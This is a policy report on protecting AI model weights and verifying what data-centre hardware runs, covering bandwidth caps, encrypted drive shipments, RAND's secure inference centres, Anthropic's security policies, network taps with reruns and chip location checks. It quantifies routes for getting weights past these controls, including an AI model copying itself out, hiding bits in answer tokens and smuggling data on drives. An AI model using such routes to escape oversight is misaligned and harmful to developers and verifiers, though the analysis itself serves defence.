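Copying out one terabyte at a limit of one megabit per second takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The cap works the same way against a hacker, malicious firmware or an AI model trying to copy itself out, and it does not depend on anyone noticing the theft. The delay also gives the developer much more time to notice.

The draft lets each organisation choose the limit. The choice is difficult because the model's useful output has to leave by the same route. The table assumes that a token, the unit of text a language model produces, takes about 32 bits.

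| Limit per second | Time to send one terabyte | Tokens of text per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 2.7 billion |
| 10 megabits | 9 days | 27 billion |
| 100 megabits | 22 hours | 270 billion |
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 2.7 trillion |

At one megabit per second, 2,700 researchers could each receive a million tokens a day. A public chatbot that sent 1,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million users would need 37 times as much bandwidth, even without images or video. The cap therefore suits a model that a company uses internally for research, the draft's primary use case, much better than a popular product. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by summarising results before sending them out.

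The cap can be weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, a thief may not need the full-size model. Developers often shrink models by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality, and such a copy would take 23 days to steal instead of 93. Second, several enclaves may hold the same model, each with its own limit. An attacker who controlled ten of them and sent a different tenth of the weights from each could steal the full-size model in about nine days. The developer should therefore set the limit according to the smallest version worth stealing and the number of enclaves that hold the model.

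The cap also does little to protect small secrets. Over a one-megabit-per-second link, a 256-bit encryption key could leave in less than a thousandth of a second, and a page of notes on a training method in a fraction of a second. RAND has a separate framework for securing research ideas like training methods, which lists 44 ways they could be stolen.

### What leaves by the door

A limit on network bandwidth does not restrict data carried out on a drive. The four cache drives in a GB200 compute tray hold about 15 terabytes, which would take nearly four years to send over a network limited to one megabit per second. If a technician carried the drives out of the building in ten minutes, the average transfer rate would be 200 gigabits per second, 200,000 times the limit.

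Encryption is the main protection, provided the key is not stored on the same tray as the encrypted data. The operator can also avoid keeping a full copy of the model on any one machine's drives, and can wipe or destroy drives before they leave the site.

The cap also makes some physical shipments necessary. Under the draft, each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A developer that wants to copy a large model to another site has to send it on encrypted drives. A developer with five sites and a new version every month would make 60 shipments a year, each containing the whole model. At least one of the two people who authorise such an operation must hold the highest clearance. It would also be sensible to send the key by a different route and release it only once the drives have arrived with their seals intact.

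Training one model across several sites would be even harder. Thiergart and colleagues admit it may be infeasible under these rules. They offer only a speculative alternative, in which couriers carry each site's updates to the others once a day, and would like to know whether long-distance links can be made safe enough instead. For other traffic between sites, the draft already requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that one supplier's mistake does not expose the data.

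An implant with its own transmitter could also get around the cap by radio. The draft therefore requires machines that process protected models to be kept in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding works only while the rack is closed, so a repair interrupts it. That is another reason to remove the weights from a machine before anyone opens it.

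### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that only runs trained models, as an alternative to securing a general-purpose data centre. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which physically let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods (mathematical proof) to check the most critical components and the rules for passing data between parts.

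*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) sets out five similar design choices. The slides, co-written by Comer of RAND, describe a planning exercise that started from the losses a data centre must avoid and then removed every feature the centre could do without.

| Design choice | Benefit for maintenance security | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent service that tolerates delays | Repairs can wait for a supervised session | Instant answers at any hour |
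| Fixed software and no networking | No routine updates or remote diagnosis | Quick fixes, new features and access to online tools |
| Custom, special-purpose design | Fewer parts to check | Cheap standard equipment |
| Restricted physical inputs | Fewer spares and tools enter | Easy upgrades and repairs |
| Minimal staff on site | Fewer people can reach a machine | Fast hands-on help |

The benefits and drawbacks in the table are mostly inferences, but they follow fairly directly from the choices. The tolerance for delay is especially useful for maintenance. By the earlier estimate, 10% spare capacity could last about 400 days, so such a site might need only one repair session a year.

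Comer and Young see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. RAND accepts that its design has limited uses and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Many AI agents now work by searching the web and operating other software, so they would be of little use in such a building.

RAND says that these centres can be built today with proven technologies, though it still recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step. In 2024, it thought SL5 was not yet attainable. The new claim covers only running models, which the developer must first train somewhere else. If the training cluster is less secure, a thief can steal the weights before they reach the secure centre.

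### What Anthropic commits to

Anthropic's policies describe in some detail how a leading developer treats insiders and physical access. In 2025 the company introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to make models harder to misuse and weights harder to steal (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)). Just before that, it narrowed the range of attackers its security standard covers. Anthropic says the previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the May 2025 version excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders compromised by a state.

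The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. A technician with a repair ticket seems to fit that definition, if technicians count as insiders. Whether they do became important in an argument about the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models.

Habryka argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to protect weights strongly against corporate espionage teams, but an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the servers. Habryka guessed there was a 6% chance that one of the three would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. Max Hodak replied in an online exchange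 that the chance was about zero, because the theft would be a felony and the company would lose far more than it could gain.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, including the cloud. Another Anthropic employee said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. This employee took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy referred instead to systems that process them. Habryka thought the wording covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

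Hodak is probably right that a large cloud company is unlikely to order a theft. But a bribed technician there could steal weights without an executive's approval, and Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether it was promising to stop that. A policy could avoid this ambiguity by naming service staff and contractors.

The policy has since changed considerably. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It also recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest access gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe, and that controls bind everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic does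 not commit to meeting these recommendations alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does plan to research stronger security and to keep central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage.

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added data centre physical security to its list of specific improvement goals because it was building more of its own data centres. It aims to achieve a "strong majority" of the list by July 2027, but the public version has redactions and the company describes such goals as targets, not firm commitments.

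Judging by a related project, physical controls have had lower priority. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned to simulate its work under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. By May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes to measure lost productivity but had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. That plan fits RAND's view that a trained model is a practical place to start, since researchers who are still developing a model need much more freedom to change software and move data.

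### Is this the place to start?

Long lead times are the best reason to invest in physical protection now. A developer can patch software in days, but it cannot add memory isolation to a finished chip or easily shield an ordinary building. IAPS found that operators were building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate and were not on track to secure them against advanced states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest security level, and warns that AI will also make less well-funded attackers more dangerous.

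That warning also supports the opposing view. AI that finds software flaws greatly helps remote attackers but barely helps someone trying to carry a tray out of a building. Expensive accelerators add little security as long as a laptop or a poorly protected server still has a copy of the weights.

Ordinary insiders have also gained unauthorized access without touching any hardware. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider reported it. Nobody took any weights, but the incident shows how much access a contractor with a minor role can get.

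The right order depends on how large each risk is. If *r*, *i* and *p* are the yearly chances of theft by remote intrusion, by ordinary insiders and through physical access, and the three are independent, the total chance is:

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *i*)(1 − *p*)

The figures below are invented to show how the priorities change.

| Situation | Remote | Insider | Physical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
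| Weak defences | 10% | 5% | 1% | 15.4% |
| The same, with no physical risk | 10% | 5% | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, with half the remote risk | 5% | 5% | 1% | 10.7% |
| Strong network and staff controls | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.0% |
| The same, with no physical risk | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% |

With weak defences, halving the remote risk helps about five times as much as eliminating the physical risk. Once the developer has dealt with the other two sources of risk, physical access accounts for half of the remaining risk.

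Most developers are probably closer to the first situation, so they should spend most of their security budget on networks, software and staff access. Supervised repairs, encrypted drives and fewer copies of the weights are cheap enough to introduce at the same time. Developers should also tell chip manufacturers now what they want from future accelerators, which costs little compared with building a shielded data centre. If they wait until physical access is their largest risk, they may remain exposed for several years while manufacturers design new chips.

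## Can an outsider verify what the hardware runs?

A developer guarding its weights wants every repaired machine to come back unaltered, but an outside inspector cannot assume that the owner wants this. Suppose two rival governments agree to run only AI models that have passed certain safety tests, and each wants to check the other's data centres. The side under inspection, called the prover, hires the technicians, writes the repair tickets and stocks the spare parts. It can also declare a working server broken as a pretext for opening it.

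The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier, because any device the verifier installs will sit close to model weights and customers' data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government that colludes with all its companies to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's secrets.

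The verifier does have one advantage over an owner guarding weights. A government that wants to stay in an agreement has to hide its cheating, so every attempt is a risk. If *P* is the chance of discovery, *C* the cost of discovery to the cheat and *G* the gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when:

*P* × *C* > *G*

If discovery would cost a government 20 times what it could gain, any chance above 5% should deter it.

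Accelerators sometimes miscalculate without any tampering, so a government whose results did not match could blame a bad chip. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends by identifying either a technical fault or malice.

### Built-in checks and sealed processors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible checks into six layers. One relies on features built into accelerators, and two use external devices, with network taps in one and analog sensors in the other. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

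Many accelerators already support attestation, and Baker and colleagues think that built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the 2025 physical tests showed that someone with access to a server can sometimes extract its signing keys, and a prover has unlimited time with its own machines. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector, for example, would have little reason to accept a report signed with a key that an American company had burnt into the chip.

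Petrie and Aarne's work on enclosures is meant to support a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which relies on a separate "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that this processor could save snapshots of the accelerator's memory, which a verifier could compare with the work the prover declared. It could also control which other chips the accelerator exchanges data with. The processor can be much simpler than a GPU, so both sides have a better chance of checking its design. An enclosure protects the two chips and, in the strictest version, destroys the accelerator if it detects tampering.

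FlexHEG relies on the enclosure detecting every opening, so the prover's technicians could not repair a sealed unit on their own. They would have to swap whole units, and the two governments would probably have to run the repair workshop together. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues) still listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions.

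### Watching from outside the chip

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. If taps cover every cable into a group of machines, the prover has to account for everything that goes in or comes out, regardless of what the chips inside report. This works only if data has no other route, so guards have to watch the building and the wiring.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power. The verifier estimates how much computing a cluster did from the power it used, then reruns a sample of the declared work to check that the declared work accounts for that total. Baker and colleagues note that this method also needs physically secured computers for the reruns. Its weakness is measurement error. If the estimate could be 2% too low, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could hide the work of 2,000, which is close to the scale that worries Baker and colleagues, thousands of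 chips running for several months. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power readings alone can distinguish training from other work when a state is trying to disguise the training.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between machines. For example, a prover could give 128 accelerators fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Text answers would fit through the slow link, but the much larger exchanges needed for training across many groups would not. The verifier would have to make sure that nobody added a cable, which is easier than checking a chip, and would not need to see any code.

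The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the accelerators and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories can make advanced chips. Inspectors would also have to test that each machine works, to expose dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case. Even a perfect count would not show what the machines are computing.

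### From a hash to a recomputed answer

Cankaya describes how a verifier could use network taps to check a single chatbot answer. The accelerators work in a "pod" of a few hundred, with a tap on the pod's connection to the rest of the data centre.

1. A user's question enters the pod and the answer leaves by the same connection. The tap sees only a stream of data and cannot tell where either begins.
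2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends out only the hashes. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives both sides the same copy. Each side records when it arrived.
3. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. It stores the traffic with a label saying what each part is.
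4. Days or months later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated set of computers at the prover's site.
5. The prover supplies the original traffic, the model and the settings it used. Computers belonging to each side hash the traffic again and compare the results with the stored hashes.
6. Each side's computers run the model on the same question and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
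7. Software checks that the agreement allows this model and this use. If the two sides' computers agree, they release a short verdict that reveals as little as possible about the answer.

Suppose the prover used a banned model to answer the question. It cannot replace the stored answer, because a new one would not match the hash. If it claims to have used an approved model, the rerun will almost certainly produce an answer that differs from the stored one. If it names the banned model, the rerun will match, but the prover will have admitted the violation. If it has lost the data, it fails the challenge.

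The prover also cannot know which answers the verifier will check. If the prover used a banned model for one request in 1,000, about 3,000 random challenges would probably expose it. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day.

An approved model doing forbidden work is harder to catch, because the rerun will match the record. Someone, or more likely another AI model, has to read the answer and judge its purpose. The verifier can recheck old records when better software is available, so the prover would have to fool future checks as well as present ones.

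The taps also have to block hidden messages. Spare fields in the packets and the timing of the packets could both carry information, so the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed overwrites those fields and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields need random numbers that neither side should be able to choose, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

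Small rounding differences between reruns leave a bigger gap. If the verifier tolerates them, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of an answer. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak out in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the prover controls every answer. Exact reruns would close the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues say that many systems can already reproduce their results bit for bit on the same hardware with the same software and batch of requests. A repair that replaces one GPU model with another would change those conditions, so the prover has to record it.

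Storing the traffic seems affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the formatting around each token adds about 200 bytes. For the same cluster, that would come to 80 gigabytes a second, or 2.5 million terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, a year's storage would cost $50 million, about 0.8% of the price of the GPUs at $30,000 each. Cankaya thinks the whole verification system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

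### Hardware that the taps never see

A tap cannot detect a secret data centre or a smuggled accelerator, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared hardware from the scope of their design. They also acknowledge that a monitored pod could run a secret computation and send out only a small result. Detecting this requires a separate check on how heavily the accelerators are being used, such as power sensors.

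Repairs could become a source of undeclared hardware. At Meta's fault rate, a country with a million accelerators would have about 91,000 faults a year. If each fault led to a replacement, and the country secretly kept using 10% of the accelerators it had reported as broken, it would gain about 9,100 a year. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

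The verifier therefore has to track each accelerator until it is repaired or destroyed. Replaced units could go to a storage site that both sides guard, where inspectors check serial numbers and confirm that units reported as broken are broken. If the prover sends a unit to a foreign manufacturer for repair, the verifier needs a record of what comes back.

### Guards instead of microscopes

Cankaya argues that guards and inspectors only have to make sure that devices are correctly installed and wired, and do not need to examine the silicon. If true, this would remove one of the biggest obstacles to verification, because photographing a large GPU's circuits is very slow and destroys the GPU.

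The scheme is designed so that the two sides never have to trust the same digital chip. They both have to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters and one-way optical links. A hardware trojan in the prover's accelerator might produce a wrong answer, but it cannot change the hash that the tap has already sent. Each side reruns the work on its own equipment, and a third party can add another set. The accelerator that does the rerun need not be trustworthy either, because a small separate computer compares the results and never sends the expected answer to the accelerator.

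Experience with nuclear arms control supports this approach. According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The argument is convincing about false answers, but some difficult inspection remains. Each side still has to trust its own small computers, and Cankaya treats a chip as untrusted unless the country made and assembled it itself. Few countries could meet that standard. Even the simple optical parts may need destructive examination, so Cankaya wants parts that inspectors can swap out and take to a laboratory at any moment.

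Correct wiring also requires that there be no hidden connections. A small transmitter on a circuit board could send data past the tap without any visible cable. Finding it might take a full and expensive board inspection, though not a microscope. Cankaya relies instead on sensors that continuously monitor for suspicious radio signals and sound.

### What a repair does to the perimeter

A repair disrupts nearly every condition that the taps depend on, because technicians open the machine, move parts in and out, and may remove shielding. At Meta's fault rate, a pod of 300 accelerators would have about 27 GPU faults a year. If each needed a visit, technicians would open the pod about every two weeks, so a single inspection when the taps are installed would soon be out of date.

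A technician could also carry data past the taps by bringing in an undeclared model on a replacement drive or taking results out on a failed one, and no hash would record it. The verifier therefore has to control drives as strictly as network cables. Both sides could agree to wipe or destroy every removed drive on site and to install only blank drives.

Cankaya includes maintenance in the list of things to monitor, and requires guards or cameras to record everyone who enters the data centre and every device they touch. The paper does not yet specify how to protect the hardware through the rest of its life, or how to install the taps securely and power them.

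The verifier could use memory challenges to check a pod before it goes back to work. The verifier fills all the pod's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces with a short deadline. A machine that has kept something else in that memory will not have all the pieces, and fetching them from elsewhere takes longer. Cankaya estimates the challenge would take tens of minutes for a pod's main memory and hours for its drives. If each repair stopped the whole pod for four hours, including the challenge, 27 repairs would take up about 1.2% of its working time.

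A memory challenge works only if the verifier knows how much memory the machine has. A replacement part with more memory than labeled could hold both the random data and a hidden model. Someone besides the prover's own staff therefore has to confirm what the technician installed. But the prover would worry just as much about foreign inspectors beside an open tray. Cankaya suggests that the prover could require inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

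The two sides could inspect a random sample of repaired servers. Suppose they choose 5% and notice half of the alterations in those they inspect. If the prover had to alter 125 servers to gain 1,000 hidden accelerators, the chance of noticing at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹²⁵ ≈ 96%

Sampling is much less likely to catch a hidden connection. A single connection could serve a whole pod, and the inspectors would have only a 2.5% chance of finding it. They should therefore check every repaired machine for unexpected transmitters and cables, and inspect only a sample more thoroughly.

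A dishonest prover could also invent failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 hardware failures a day, and that the prover could send about 1,000 bits a day by choosing when answers break off. That is too little to leak a meaningful share of a model's weights. Invented failures would be more useful to the prover as an excuse to open machines. Cankaya and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious failure rates, but operators' published rates differ tenfold, so the verifier would need a long record from the same cluster to know what is normal.

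The verifier's own equipment will break too. If the prover repairs a tap, the verifier can no longer rely on it, and if the verifier repairs it, the prover may suspect an implant. To address this, the verifier can bring ten identical replacements and let the prover choose nine to take apart. An altered unit has a one in ten chance of going into service, although this works only for parts that the prover can examine thoroughly. The pod should stop until the new tap is running, because the verifier cannot later check unrecorded traffic.

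### Which designs could start soon

| Method | What it assumes about physical access | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation on the accelerator | Nobody has extracted a key or altered the chip | Available on some chips, but not secure enough against a state |
| FlexHEG | The enclosure detects every opening | Under development |
| Network taps and reruns | Data has no other route, even during repairs | Many components exist, but the full system is untested |
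| Analog sensors | Nobody interferes with the sensors | Technical problems remain |
| Limits on connections | Nobody adds a link | Needs only small changes to existing technology |
| Inspection and custody | Inspectors can enter and count every accelerator | Could start now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | No access to the machines needed | Could start now, with uncertain results |

Baker and colleagues think each of their six layers could eventually verify an agreement alone, but that states should combine them so that the others still work if one fails. They expect the technical layers to be open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they surveyed need years of development, but that wider physical access could often make up for missing technology.

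An agreement signed soon would therefore have to depend mainly on inspectors and informants. Maintenance workers could be unusually useful informants because a prover that wanted to alter many machines would need their help. If 50 technicians knew about the cheating and each had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 64% chance that at least one reported it that year. Loyalty, or fear of what their government would do to an informant's family, could make the real figure much lower.

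### Backdoors and location checks

Governments are already arguing about a much simpler check, which would show where a chip is. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that allowed remote access or control. The following week it published a longer reply rejecting backdoors, kill switches and spyware, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes. NVIDIA argued there that hidden controls would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

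NVIDIA's argument against hidden controls is sound, but Beijing has no good way to confirm the company's denial that its chips contain them, because no test can rule out a trojan in chips that large. Nobody has published evidence of such a backdoor.

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the proposal that worried China. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it does not require a kill switch or anything else that could hinder a chip's operation.

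The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July 2025, listed several acceptable checks. An exporter could use on-site audits, written certifications from an American company that controls the chips, or "pings" from a trusted server. A ping measures how long a chip takes to reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than:

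*d* = *ct* ÷ 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals travel more slowly through cables, so the true distance is shorter.

A distant chip can't reply sooner than its distance allows, but the server also has to know that the right chip is replying. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the chip's private key as the main danger, because a different computer could then answer from the approved location. An owner who can open the machine has the best opportunity to steal the key. On-site audits don't depend on a key, but they cost more and happen less often.

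The industry disagrees with supporters of the bill about whether pings would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when journalists asked for confirmation.

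NVIDIA has since taken voluntary steps to track its chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software estimates location from communication delays and data reported by the servers. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

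NVIDIA's public position on smuggling has also changed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang (2026) said in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he offered to work with the government.

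The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. In July, Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and expected the text of the defence bill within days.

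*Chip Security*, a House amendment from June (Huizenga, 2026), begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them. If the final bill accepts certifications instead of pings or audits, outsiders will largely have to trust the company that holds the chips and arranges their repair.
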